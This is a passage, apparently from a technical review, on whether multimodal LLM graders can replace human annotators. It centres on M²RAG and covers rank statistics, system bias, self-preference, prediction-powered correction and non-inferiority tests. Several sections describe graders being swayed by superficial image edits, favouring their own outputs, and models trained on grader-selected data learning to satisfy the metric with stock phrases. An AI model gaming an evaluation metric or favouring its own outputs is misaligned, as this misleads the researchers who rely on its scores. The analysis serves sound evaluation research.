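In more than half of the errors, the model answered the direct question correctly but still failed to penalise the false response. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Even so, the graders did much better when the false copy also contained bad reasoning, which suggests they relied heavily on the quality of the writing. Both graders are small models, and larger ones would probably make fewer errors.

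According to *MJ1* (2026), part of the problem is that a model's attention to the image fades as it writes a long assessment. The paper proposes having the grader describe the images first, then check each claim in the response against that description. Fading attention should matter less in M²RAG, where the grader writes only a brief reason before its score.

Describing an image first doesn't always help. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson showed models computer-generated human bodies, half of them with joints in impossible positions. A human evaluator told the two kinds apart 78.2% of the time, compared with 51.6% for GPT-4o and 52.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is about chance. The models tended to label energetic but normal poses, such as running or kicking a ball, as impossible. When they had to estimate the joint angles first, the estimates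 were reasonable, but GPT-4o's accuracy was still only 46%.

GPT-4o's overall preferences between pairs of generated images agreed much better with human preferences, with a correlation of 0.46, the highest of the five general-purpose models in the study. A check based only on overall preferences would not have revealed that GPT-4o couldn't judge anatomy.

Newer models are considerably better at visual perception. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary text and image tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when each had to be right on every one of several tries and on close variants of the same task. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with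 text.

Kelly and colleagues built their test from tasks that at least one model had failed, so error rates on ordinary images are probably lower. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another collection of visual questions that people find easy, still reports consistent weaknesses across models. But the difference between results from one try and from several in Kelly and colleagues' test means that models make some errors on only some tries. Averaging a few runs of the grader would reduce those errors, but not the ones where a model misses the same detail every time.

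A grader that misses details will probably misjudge helpfulness more than any other M²RAG criterion. In folding instructions, a diagram of the fourth fold placed beside the text for the third can still score fairly well on coherence because the subject is right, but it may mislead the reader. One arrow pointing the wrong way could make an otherwise good diagram useless.

Graders can also respond to parts of an image that should not affect the score. *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that superficial changes, such as higher brightness or added text, could raise the scores given by all eight models tested. Added text may affect coherence scores the most, since a title card reading "Paper Airplanes" matches the subject of every paragraph in the answer.

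### Errors that graders and annotators share

Sorting items by agreement can expose errors that only the grader makes, but not errors that the annotators make too, because these look like agreement. For example, if the grader and the annotators both favored attractive pictures that explain nothing, every correlation would rise.

Suppose 30% of the variation in annotators' helpfulness ratings comes from how useful the image really is, 20% from how attractive it is, and 50% from individual error. If usefulness and attractiveness are unrelated, two annotators' ratings have a correlation of 0.50, close to the M²RAG figures. The table shows three graders that make no random errors.

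| What the grader measures | Correlation with an annotator | Correlation with real usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness only | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| The annotators' mixture of usefulness and attractiveness | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Attractiveness only | 0.45 | 0.00 |

The usual check would rank the second grader above the first, even though the first is perfect. The third grader contributes nothing of value, but its agreement with people comes within 0.05 of human-human agreement. More annotators wouldn't help, because they would have the same preference. Researchers who trained a grader to ignore attractiveness could see its agreement with people fall and conclude they had made it worse.

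It is unclear how strong this effect is in practice. Parthasarathy and colleagues found that attractiveness was closely related to overall preference for human raters, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But their raters were choosing the better picture overall, so attractiveness was a legitimate consideration. Favoring attractive pictures would be an error only under a criterion like M²RAG's helpfulness, which measures how much the image helps the reader understand the text. Helpfulness is probably the most vulnerable of the three criteria to this error, since a pleasant picture can easily feel helpful, while reference depends mostly on what the text mentions.

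An annotator and a grader can also miss the same error because they follow the same instructions. M²RAG's image criteria cover only how well an image fits the neighbouring text. If the text describes the wrong fold for a paper airplane and the diagram shows the same wrong fold, raters who follow the instructions will give the diagram a high score. The coherence criterion is the most vulnerable to this problem because it requires only that the image match the text. Both raters have applied the written criteria correctly, but a reader who follows the answer will still fold the airplane incorrectly.

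Finding errors of this kind requires evidence other than ratings. For the paper airplane, researchers could give two groups of readers the same instructions, one with the picture and one without, and count how many in each group fold it correctly. If people and models both score an image highly but it doesn't affect how many readers succeed, its attractiveness may well have misled both.

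## From scores on single images to rankings of systems

Researchers usually check a grader on single items but then use it to compare systems. Ma and colleagues checked GPT-4o against annotators on 200 samples, then used its average scores to rank 32 combinations of a model and a way of writing answers. A grader can agree well with people on single images but rank systems poorly, or the reverse.

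### Random error and system bias

A grader's score for one image can be split into three parts:

score = signal + system bias + random error

As before, the signal is what the annotators' ratings have in common. The system bias is how far the grader overrates or underrates one system's images on average. The random error varies from image to image.

Suppose the random error has a standard deviation of 2 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Over 200 images the errors largely cancel, leaving a standard error of 2/√200, or 0.14, in the system's average. A bias of 0.5 towards that system is still 0.5 after averaging.

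The table compares two imaginary graders. The true averages of the two systems are 6.0 and 5.7, and the true quality of single images varies with a standard deviation of 2.

| Grader | Random error | Bias towards the weaker system | Correlation with the signal on single images | Chance of the right order with 200 images per system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy but even-handed | 2 | 0 | 0.71 | 93% |
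| Precise but biased | 1 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 2% |

With 2,000 images per system, the first grader would rank the systems correctly nearly every time, while the second would rank them wrongly nearly every time. The second grader would still do better in a check on single images.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) found both patterns in text-only data. Five graders judged 4,000 pairs of chatbot replies from nine systems, and each pair already had one user's vote. Voters clearly preferred one system over the other in 23 pairs of systems. The last column of the table counts the pairs for which a grader did not reliably reproduce that preference at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts.

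| Grader | Agreement with single votes (kappa) | ρ with the voters' ranking of systems | Pairs of systems not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.22 | 16 |

The first two graders had low agreement with single votes but ranked the systems almost as voters did, partly because a single vote is itself noisy. These graders needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23 pairs, while at least 50 votes were needed on eight pairs. For the other three graders, more verdicts often didn't help, which is what a system bias would cause. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so its result may not reflect the model at its best.

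Haiku and Sonnet have similar kappas, but their rankings differ a lot. Researchers therefore need to measure system bias directly. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (2024) does this for machine translation. It converts a metric's scores to the human scale, calculates the metric's error for each system, and takes the range of those errors. If the scores are too high by the same amount for every system, the range is zero and the ranking is correct.

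### How little a ranking of a few systems can show

The obvious check is to rank the systems once by human ratings and once by the grader's scores, then compute the rank correlation ρ between the two rankings. Ku and colleagues did this for GPT-4V, the older of their two main graders. The table's last column gives the chance that a random ranking would agree with the human ranking at least as well as the grader's does.

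| Task | Systems | GPT-4V's ρ on single images | GPT-4V's ρ on the ranking | Chance for a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating an image from a text prompt | 5 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 4% |
| Editing a marked area | 4 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 17% |
| Editing by text instruction | 8 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 4% |
| Generating an image of a given subject | 4 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 46% |
| Putting a subject into an existing image | 3 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 50% |
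| Combining two subjects | 3 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 17% |
| Generating an image from a guide | 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 50% |

The 0.90 and the 0.20 each come from a single swap, though they look like a success and a failure. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of five systems gives a ρ of 0.90, and swapping two systems that are two places apart in a ranking of four gives 0.20. With two systems, ρ can only be 1 or −1, so a random ranking has a 50% chance of scoring 1.

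Some measures that were much weaker on single images also ranked systems well. LPIPS, which measures how different two images look, had a correlation of −0.07 with human ratings of single images edited in a marked area, but its ranking of the four systems had a correlation of 0.80 with the human ranking. LLaVA, an open model, ranked the three systems that combine two subjects in the same order as human raters did, although its correlation on single images was only 0.11.

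Ku and colleagues point out that GPT-4V's ranking correlation is positive on all seven tasks. This is better evidence than any single correlation, since a random grader would get seven positive correlations less than 1% of the time. But it shows only that GPT-4V is better than random. Even a ρ of 0.90 over 12 systems would have a 95% interval from about 0.60 to 0.98.

### When two graders agree with each other

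*IntReal* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for image-text answers, reports both kinds of agreement. It scores systems that generate both the text and the pictures for documents such as travel guides, recipes and stories. Its main grader is Gemma 4, an open model. Experts compared the outputs of five systems in 750 pairs, and the automatic scores agreed with their choice of winner in 83.3% of the pairs.

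The 83.3% figure is an average over five measures, two of which don't use a grader. Those two compare images using DINO, a vision network that turns each image into a list of numbers. Some of the comparisons must also have been easy. On richness of text, one system scored 91 out of 100 and the other four scored between 14 and 25, so four of the ten possible pairings had a wide gap. Yu, Qin and colleagues give no human-human figure to compare with the 83.3%.

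They also replaced Gemma 4 with Qwen3.6, another open model of similar size, and report that the two graders' system rankings correlated above 0.9 on all three measures that use a grader. This is useful evidence that the rankings don't depend on a quirk of Gemma 4. But if both graders overrate long texts, both will rank long-winded systems too high, and their rankings will still match. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) makes the same objection to panels of graders, whose members may agree because they share a bias.

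Han and Kim tested how much a second grader adds. Haiku and Flash-Lite, which come from different companies, each agreed with voters about which system was better on 22 of the 23 pairs, and both were wrong on the same remaining pair. Requiring Haiku and Luna to agree removed most of Luna's mistakes but left a conclusion on only eight pairs. Han and Kim also cite an analysis by the Arena team in which twelve models judged chatbot replies. Even when all twelve chose the same reply, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Some of that disagreement is noise in the votes, but unanimity among graders was a poor predictor of an individual voter's choice.

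### What M²RAG's scores can rank

M²RAG reports average coherence scores of 73.4, 73.3 and 73.0 out of 100 for three models that used the multi-step method and worked from written descriptions of the images. The check on 200 samples gives no basis for ranking them. A random error of 2 points out of 10 is 20 points on this scale, so the difference between two models' averages over 200 images would have a standard error of 2.0. Answers can contain several images, but even 2,000 images per model would leave a standard error of 0.6. GPT-4o's average of 73.3 fell to 72.0 when Ma and colleagues went from 200 questions to all 1,000, a drop about three times the gap between the first and third models.

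By contrast, a system bias would have to be nearly 5 points out of 10 to create the gap in average reference scores noted earlier, 29.6 for single-step answers against 78.1 for multi-step ones. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. For GPT-4o, it shrank from 49 points on 200 questions to 34 on 1,000, mostly because the single-step score rose from 32.2 to 47.2. Ma and colleagues don't explain this rise.

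Multi-step answers almost certainly mention their images more, since the last step rewrites each passage to include information from its image. It is harder to say whether that makes them better, because the reference prompt gives 7 points or more to any explicit and broadly correct mention. A system can therefore raise its score by adding a phrase like "as illustrated in the image", which appears in one of the published example answers. The table shows what changed for GPT-4o on the 200 questions when it worked from written descriptions of the images.

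| Measure | Single-step | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 72.2 | 73.3 |
| Helpfulness | 63.8 | 65.8 |
| Reference | 32.2 | 81.5 |
| Image recall | 75.8 | 100.0 |
| Faithfulness to the sources | 88.8 | 81.8 |
| Overall (average of eight measures) | 74.9 | 83.6 |

Reference alone accounts for 6.2 points of the 8.7-point rise in the overall score. The images fit the text barely better than before, and the text is less faithful to its sources. A reader might still prefer the multi-step answers, because a sentence that explains a diagram can help. But the overall score would rise almost as much if the sentences only referred to the images without explaining them.

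### Training on the grader's favourites

In M²RAG, GPT-4o graded the answers, was one of the systems evaluated, and wrote about 3,000 multi-step answers as candidate training data. Ma and colleagues used the image scores to select 1,600 of these, trained three small models on them, and evaluated the models with the same measures.

Choosing answers by their scores also selects for the grader's errors. If the filter had used coherence alone, and GPT-4o's correlation with the signal was 0.73 as estimated earlier, only about 53% (0.73²) of the chosen answers' lead in score would reflect the signal, and the rest would be error. Random errors do little harm here because a model can't learn them, but it can learn a consistent error, such as too much credit for stock phrases about the image.

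The table shows scores on the 200 questions before and after training. The results are consistent with the small models having learned to satisfy the filter's measures.

| Small model | Reference | Helpfulness | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3 → 75.2 | 46.6 → 60.6 | 79.8 → 74.9 | 68.0 → 78.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2 → 73.9 | 48.4 → 58.8 | 74.2 → 75.3 | 66.4 → 76.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 23.6 → 73.5 | 39.3 → 57.4 | 69.0 → 57.2 | 57.6 → 73.2 |

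Ma and colleagues note that fluency declined and suggest that this may be because the filter has no text measures. They also conclude that the small models outperform GPT-4o. The best small model does beat single-step GPT-4o overall, by 78.6 to 74.9, but only because of its score on the reference measure. On the average of the other seven measures, GPT-4o leads by 81.1 to 79.1.

Some of the gains are probably real. The small models improved at choosing images that suit the text. They also learned from multi-step answers, and could have picked up that style without any filter. Training the same models on 1,600 answers chosen at random from the 3,000 would show how much the filter added. Human ratings of the trained models' answers would show how much of the improvement readers notice.

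Yu, Qin and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model directly to raise a score. Their rewards came from the same kinds of measures as their benchmark. After this training, one model's average rose from 72.3 to 73.8. Image diversity, image quality and fit with the context all improved, while the two text measures, which were not among the rewards, fell slightly. They kept the training and test questions separate, so the model could not memorise the test answers, but it could still learn habits that the measures reward.

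### Do graders favour their own answers?

GPT-4o might also have favoured its own answers in M²RAG. Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that gives its own answers high scores may simply write good answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a model's scores for its own answers with separate, trusted judgments of their quality.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) compared graders with each other instead. Twelve multimodal models each captioned 4,500 photographs and then scored all the captions. Koyama and colleagues adjusted for how generous each grader was, then measured how far each model's score for its own captions exceeded the average score those captions got from all twelve graders. Every model favoured its own captions, by 0.86 to 3.03 standard deviations when no reference captions were available. GPT-4o was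 near the low end at 1.08. These figures measure how unusual a grader's opinion of its own captions is, not how many points the bias adds to their scores.

Graders also tended to favour related models, such as those built on the same language model. Combining five graders greatly reduced the bias. The combination scored GPT-4o's captions only 0.23 standard deviations above average and agreed with human ratings about as closely as GPT-4o alone did.

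*OpenING* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) studies answers closer to M²RAG's. People and GPT-4o each compared image-text answers from ten AI systems and from human authors. One of the systems combined GPT-4o with the image generator DALL-E 3. GPT-4o matched the human choice in 71% of comparisons. The two resulting rankings have a ρ of 0.95 but differ in first place.

| Source of the answers | Share of comparisons won, human judges | Share won, GPT-4o as judge |
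|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 83.3% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o with DALL-E 3 | 78.4% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 with Flux | 65.6% | 71.8% |

GPT-4o made a mistake about the two best sources despite a ranking correlation of 0.95. Self-preference is an obvious possible explanation, and Zhou and colleagues report other signs of it. For example, GPT-4o gave its own answers a 10 for matching human preferences and the human authors' answers an average of 9. But it also raised the Gemini system's share of wins by 6.2 points, nearly as much as the 7.3 points it added to its own. Human judges preferred GPT-4o's text to the human authors' text when they saw no pictures, so GPT-4o may mostly have given the writing more weight than people did.

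A grader's maker does not reliably predict which systems the grader favours. In Han and Kim's data, Claude Opus 5.5 favoured Anthropic's systems and placed Claude Opus 4 fourth of nine, where voters placed it seventh, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored Anthropic's systems lower than voters did. GPT-6 Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's systems over those of its maker, OpenAI. Graders can also favour a whole class of systems. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found that model graders ranked search systems built on language models above reference systems, completely reversing the order from human ratings.

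Self-preference is probably not the main problem in M²RAG. GPT-4o's bias was fairly small in Koyama and colleagues' test, and the pictures it graded in M²RAG came from the web, although it wrote some of the text around them. It also ranked Qwen2.5-72B above itself overall, by 83.8 to 83.6. But a gap that small could easily hide a modest bias, and the three trained models may also benefit from any bias because they learned from GPT-4o's answers.

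### Correcting the grader with a few human ratings

Researchers don't have to choose between a few human ratings and many grader scores. As *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes the dilemma, a small human sample is unbiased but imprecise, while a large set of automatic scores is precise but may be biased. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. The grader scores everything, people rate a random subset, and the subset shows how far the grader is off:

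corrected average = grader's average on all items − average of (grader's score − human score) on the subset

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no ratings, this estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the grader is. Suppose two systems have 1,000 images each, and annotators rate 100 from each.

| System | Grader's average on 1,000 images | Grader's average excess on the 100 | Corrected average |
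|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.4 | 0.7 | 5.7 |
| B | 6.1 | 0.1 | 6.0 |

The correction reverses the order of A and B, but it also adds uncertainty. If the difference between the grader's score and the human score has a standard deviation of 2 across images, each correction has a standard error of 0.2. The corrected gap of 0.3 then has a standard error of at least 0.28, so we still can't tell which system ranks higher.

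The grader's scores help more when they correlate more strongly with the human ratings. M²RAG reports a correlation of 0.56 for helpfulness. At that correlation, using the plain formula and assuming the two sets of scores are equally spread out, 100 human ratings combined with the grader's scores would give an estimate about as precise as 112 human ratings alone. Below a correlation of 0.5, adding the grader's scores would make the estimate worse than using the human ratings alone.

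A better version multiplies the grader's scores by a weight that shrinks as the correlation falls. The estimate is then as precise as one based on 1/(1 − r²(1 − n/N)) times as many human ratings without the grader, where r is the correlation, n is the number of human ratings and N is the number of items. The table gives the result for 100 human ratings and 1,000 items.

| Correlation with human ratings | 100 human ratings are worth about |
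|---|---|
| 0.45 | 122 |
| 0.56 | 139 |
| 0.70 | 179 |
| 0.80 | 236 |
| 0.90 | 369 |

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises against using a grader at all when r² is below 0.2, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45. M²RAG's grader meets this threshold on all three criteria, but those correlations probably come from several systems pooled together. When researchers correct each system's average separately, the relevant correlation is the one within that system's images, which is often lower.

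Han and Kim cite a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that a grader no more accurate than the systems it evaluates can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This limit often applies when researchers test the newest models, where saving labels would help most.

*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) applied the correction to rankings, using human-verified answers for 5% of the questions in text benchmarks. The corrected rankings correlated with the true order at 0.77 on a set of science questions and 0.79 on a set of mathematics problems. The intervals were wide, from about 0.45 to 0.9.

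The method only works if annotators rate a random subset of the answers. If they rate the most interesting answers, or the ones on which graders disagree, the measured excess won't apply to the rest. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* also recommends developing the grader's prompt on separate items, since a prompt adjusted to fit the subset would look more accurate there than elsewhere. The correction matches the grader's averages to the annotators', so any bias the annotators share will remain.

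Each system needs its own human ratings, because each may have its own bias. This would be affordable for M²RAG. Rating 100 images from each of the 32 set-ups on one criterion, at thirty seconds per image, would take about 27 hours and cost about $127 at the wage Ma and colleagues paid.

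## Stronger tests of whether a grader can replace an annotator

GPT-4o's helpfulness scores in M²RAG had an average ρ of 0.56 with the annotators' scores, and the annotators' scores had an average ρ of 0.53 with each other. Ma and colleagues compared such pairs of figures and judged them close enough. Newer tests include three steps that they left out: setting beforehand how far the grader can fall short and still count as a replacement, testing the difference between the two figures, and stating a rule for turning the result into a decision.

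### Non-inferiority

An ordinary significance test is little help here because it starts by assuming that the two correlations are equal. With only 20 images, it would find no significant difference even for many poor graders. For a non-inferiority test, researchers first choose a margin, which is the largest loss they would accept. The test then assumes that the grader is worse than a person by more than this margin, and the grader passes only if the data make that implausible. This means the whole confidence interval for the difference (grader minus person) has to lie above minus the margin. A grader that is much better than people can pass this test but would fail an equivalence test.

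The table applies this to M²RAG, using the rough margin of error of 0.07 estimated earlier for the difference between the two averages.

| Criterion | Grader-human ρ minus human-human ρ | Approximate 95% interval | Margin of 0.05 | Margin of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.01 | −0.06 to 0.08 | Fails | Passes |
| Helpfulness | 0.03 | −0.04 to 0.10 | Passes | Passes |
| Reference | 0.00 | −0.07 to 0.07 | Fails | Passes |

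The two failures show that 200 images are too few to rule out a loss of 0.05, not that GPT-4o is worse than an annotator. Since the margin decides the outcome on two of the three criteria, researchers should choose it before they see the ratings.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) uses non-inferiority in a procedure for testing whether a grader can replace an annotator. The procedure needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

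The procedure leaves out one annotator at a time and compares that person with the grader on each item. Whichever is closer to the remaining annotators' scores wins the item, and a tie counts as a win for both. For numerical scores, distance is the square root of the average squared difference. Suppose three annotators give a diagram 8, 6 and 5 for helpfulness, and the grader gives it a 6. When the first annotator is left out, the grader differs from the other two by 0 and 1 points, while the first annotator differs from them by 2 and 3, so the grader wins.

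The next step is to set a margin that reflects how much cheaper the grader is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. A margin of 0.2 means that, in every hundred images, the annotator may be closer on up to 20 more than the grader is. A paired t-test then checks whether the grader's true shortfall is smaller than the margin.

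For example, suppose the annotator is closer on 45 of 100 images, the grader is closer on 40, and they tie on 15. The grader is behind by 5 percentage points, and with a margin of 0.2 the p-value is about 0.054. With 200 images and the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.011.

Each annotator gets a separate test, so the grader has several chances to win by luck. Calderon and colleagues correct for this with the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which requires smaller p-values when there are more tests. With three annotators, the grader beats two of them if their p-values are both at most 0.018, and all three if every p-value is at most 0.027. It passes overall if it beats at least half of the annotators, which here means at least two of the three.

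A grader can therefore pass while agreeing with the group slightly less than each person it would replace. The test allows this deliberately, but the recommended margins are generous. If there are no ties, a margin of 0.2 lets a grader pass even when an expert is closer to the group on nearly 60% of images. The margin is also widest for experts, whose judgment researchers probably most want to preserve.

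Two of the ten datasets in the study involve images. In one, six undergraduates rated skin lesions on five features, such as asymmetry and the number of colours.

| Grader | Pearson's r with annotators | Share of annotators beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.73 | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.72 | 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.70 | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0% |

Calderon and colleagues list this among the datasets on which almost all models pass, but by their figures only two of the four passed. The correlations are nearly equal, so it would have been hard to tell this from them. Pooling the features also seems to inflate the correlations, because each grader's r is higher across all the features than on any single one. One likely reason is that the number of colours runs from 1 to 6, while the other features run from 0 to 2.

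When tested on one feature at a time, all four graders passed on the number of colours and the presence of a bluish glow, but none passed on asymmetry or border irregularity. A pass on the pooled ratings would have hidden these failures, so M²RAG's three criteria need separate tests too.

The other dataset contains short descriptions of tangrams, which are pictures made from seven geometric pieces. Only Gemini 1.5 Flash passed, beating 66% of the 50 crowd workers. That result depends on which language model is used to measure the similarity of two descriptions. Calderon and colleagues tried four, and Flash passed with two.

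The test can also favor a grader that gives almost every item the most common score. In a set of news summaries, three experts gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time, and Mistral, a small open model, gave it 97% of the time. Mistral's scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with the experts', but it beat all three experts because it tied with them on most summaries. Five other models had correlations between 0.52 and 0.62 and beat none of the experts. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with rare scores. Reporting ρ next to the test would also reveal the problem.

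### AltRA-Test

The alternative annotator test works only if the same people rate many of the same items, which they often don't in crowdsourced data. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, including Calderon and Reichart, 2026) removes this requirement.

Their test draws a bootstrap sample of items and three human ratings for each item. It computes Krippendorff's alpha for these ratings, replaces one of the three on every item with the grader's, and computes alpha again. Both alphas come from the same items, so the difference between them reflects only the replacement. The test repeats this 300 times. The grader passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions, alpha falls by no more than a margin of 0.1 × (1 − human alpha), which corresponds to a 10% increase in disagreement.

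We can translate the margin into correlations. If the grader's scores have the same average and spread as the annotators', alpha for the mixed ratings is roughly the average of one human-human and two grader-human correlations. For coherence in M²RAG, annotators correlate at 0.51 and the margin is 0.049, so a grader could pass with a correlation to the annotators as low as 0.44. GPT-4o's correlation is 0.52, well above that, so it would probably pass if its scores were also at the annotators' level, which correlations don't measure.

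The test is much stricter where people agree closely. In Flickr8k-Expert, one of its 20 datasets, three annotators rated the quality of photo captions on a four-level scale. Of all the datasets, this is the closest to judging whether a text and an image belong together. Human alpha is 0.87, so the margin is 0.013 and alpha must stay above 0.857 after the replacement. With the default prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning, the best grader was Gemini 3.7 Flash, which failed with an alpha of 0.85. GPT-5.6 Terra reached 0.86 when its prompt included examples, but it also failed because too many of the repetitions fell below 0.857.

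By the same conversion, an alpha of 0.85 means that the grader agreed with people at about 0.84. That grader failed, but one with a correlation of 0.45 could pass on M²RAG's coherence ratings. Passing therefore indicates that a grader is about as good as the available annotators, but its scores may still be inaccurate.

The two tests can also give different results. GPT-5.6 Terra passed the alternative annotator test on the same captions by beating two of the three people. The tests gave the same result for 68 of 94 combinations of a grader and a dataset. Omar and colleagues point out that these datasets have no correct labels to show which test is right. Researchers should therefore choose both the test and the margin before they see the results.

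Some evidence suggests that AltRA-Test makes sensible decisions. Omar and colleagues simulated graders that made more or fewer errors than people. With 200 items, 98% of the better graders and about 1% of the worse ones passed. One real dataset, of small photographs of objects such as animals and vehicles, does have correct labels. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of a grader and a prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

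The 20 datasets cover text, images, audio and video, and five are image datasets. With the default prompt, graders passed in 71 of 201 grader-dataset combinations (35.3%). The pass rate rises to 47.3% if each grader uses its best prompt, but this is probably a little too high because trying up to five prompts on the same items gives a grader several chances to pass. The task mattered more than the grader. Every grader passed at reading star ratings from restaurant reviews, and none passed at judging how persuasive an argument is.

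Omar and colleagues recommend at least 100 items because graders that passed with 300 typically needed only about 110. The estimate of 110 comes only from graders that passed, and a grader barely as good as the annotators would need more.

The margin widens as people disagree more, so the test becomes unreliable when they hardly agree. In simulations, a grader that scored at random never passed when human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed in 6% to 12% of runs when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in most runs when alpha was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. Two of their five image datasets, on preferences between generated images and between web page designs, have an alpha of only 0.12, so passes on them mean little. Agreement in M²RAG is well above 0.2.

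### Judge's Verdict

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, use the spread of agreement among people instead of a margin. Three experts and 54 graders compared 1,994 answers with reference answers, using text and PDF documents. A grader first needed a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average expert rating, and 36 met this requirement. The second step compares each grader's average Cohen's kappa with the three experts against the kappas between the experts. Twenty-three graders were within one standard deviation of the human average, which Han and colleagues call human-like, and four were above that range.

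The second step is meant to catch offsets. In Han and colleagues' example, a grader that scores every answer 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1 could have a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45.

Neither step transfers well to M²RAG. The first has a fixed threshold of 0.80, which a fourth annotator would fail on coherence because their expected correlation is only about 0.62. In the second step, the spread comes from only three pairs of annotators, and one erratic annotator would widen it and make the test easier to pass. For coherence, the three human correlations would give a human-like range of about 0.47 to 0.55. GPT-4o would fall inside it, but the range ignores chance in the choice of images.

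Han and colleagues' results also seem inconsistent. They give the average kappa between experts as 0.801, but the published scores fit an average of about 0.78. They say the human average varies with the grader in this step, although the same experts' ratings should give the same average every time. If the average were 0.801 and the spread stayed the same, only about a dozen of the 27 top graders would qualify.

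### Errors that the tests catch and miss

The table shows how four imaginary graders would do on ratings like M²RAG's for coherence, if scores are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 2.5 points and the sample is large. To pass the alternative annotator test with a margin of 0.2, a grader must be closer to the remaining annotators than the left-out annotator is on more than 40% of images. To pass AltRA-Test, alpha must stay above 0.46.

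| Grader | ρ with annotators | Images on which it is closer | Alpha after the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as one annotator | 0.51 | 50% | 0.51 |
| The same, but one point too generous | 0.51 | 46% | 0.48 |
| The same, but two points too generous | 0.51 | 37% | 0.38 |
| Gives every image the average score | Undefined | 50% | 0.26 |

Both tests detect the two-point offset, which ρ can't detect, but both miss a one-point offset. The last grader is useless and clearly fails AltRA-Test, but it passes the alternative annotator test because the average score is a safe guess when annotators disagree this much.

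None of these tests can detect errors that the annotators share with the grader, and they can even count against a grader that avoids those errors. When Omar and colleagues biased only the simulated humans towards particular wrong labels, 91% of the better graders passed AltRA-Test, compared with close to 100% when the graders had the bias too.

A grader can also pass all of these tests while favouring one system, if the sample mixes several, or while serving some readers badly. On a set of conversations rated for safety, four graders passed AltRA-Test with all the annotators together, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The failures were narrow, and with 13 tests some could be due to chance. A grader that scores from the text alone can also pass.

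### A protocol for the three M²RAG criteria

Suppose researchers want a new grader to replace one annotator on coherence, helpfulness and reference. They could start with a margin of 0.07 for the difference in ρ, which is close to what AltRA-Test would allow. A grader that falls short by the full margin on coherence is worth about 0.6 of an annotator, by the Spearman-Brown formula. Researchers who find that too lenient can choose a smaller margin, but a margin of 0.05 requires about twice as many images.

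With a margin of 0.07, a grader exactly as good as an annotator would pass about 80% of the time on 400 images, but only half the time on 200. Three annotators rating 400 images on three criteria produce 3,600 ratings. At 30 seconds each, the ratings would take 30 hours and cost about $143 at the wage Ma and colleagues paid, or $2,550 at $85 an hour.

The images should come from the systems that the grader will score in practice. Taking one random image from each of 400 answers avoids having several images from the same answer. If there are eight systems, 50 answers from each also allow a rough estimate of ρ within each system. The researchers should first finish the grader's prompt using other images.

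Each annotator rates alone, with the same written criteria and the same surrounding text as the grader. Annotators don't see the grader's scores, each other's scores or the name of the system. The images appear in random order, and they finish one criterion before starting the next, so that a high score for coherence is less likely to influence the score for helpfulness.

Showing people the grader's score and asking whether they accept it is quicker than collecting independent scores, but it is a much weaker test. A person who accepts any score within two points of their own would accept a 5 for every image they would have rated from 3 to 7. Seeing the score can also pull people's own scores towards it. Suppose the correlations before annotators see the grader's scores are those for coherence in M²RAG, and each annotator then moves a quarter of the way from their own score to the grader's.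 The grader-human correlation would rise from 0.52 to 0.71 and the human-human correlation from 0.51 to 0.66. The grader would then look clearly better than a person, although it has not changed. Asking for approval is still a reasonable way to find gross mistakes.

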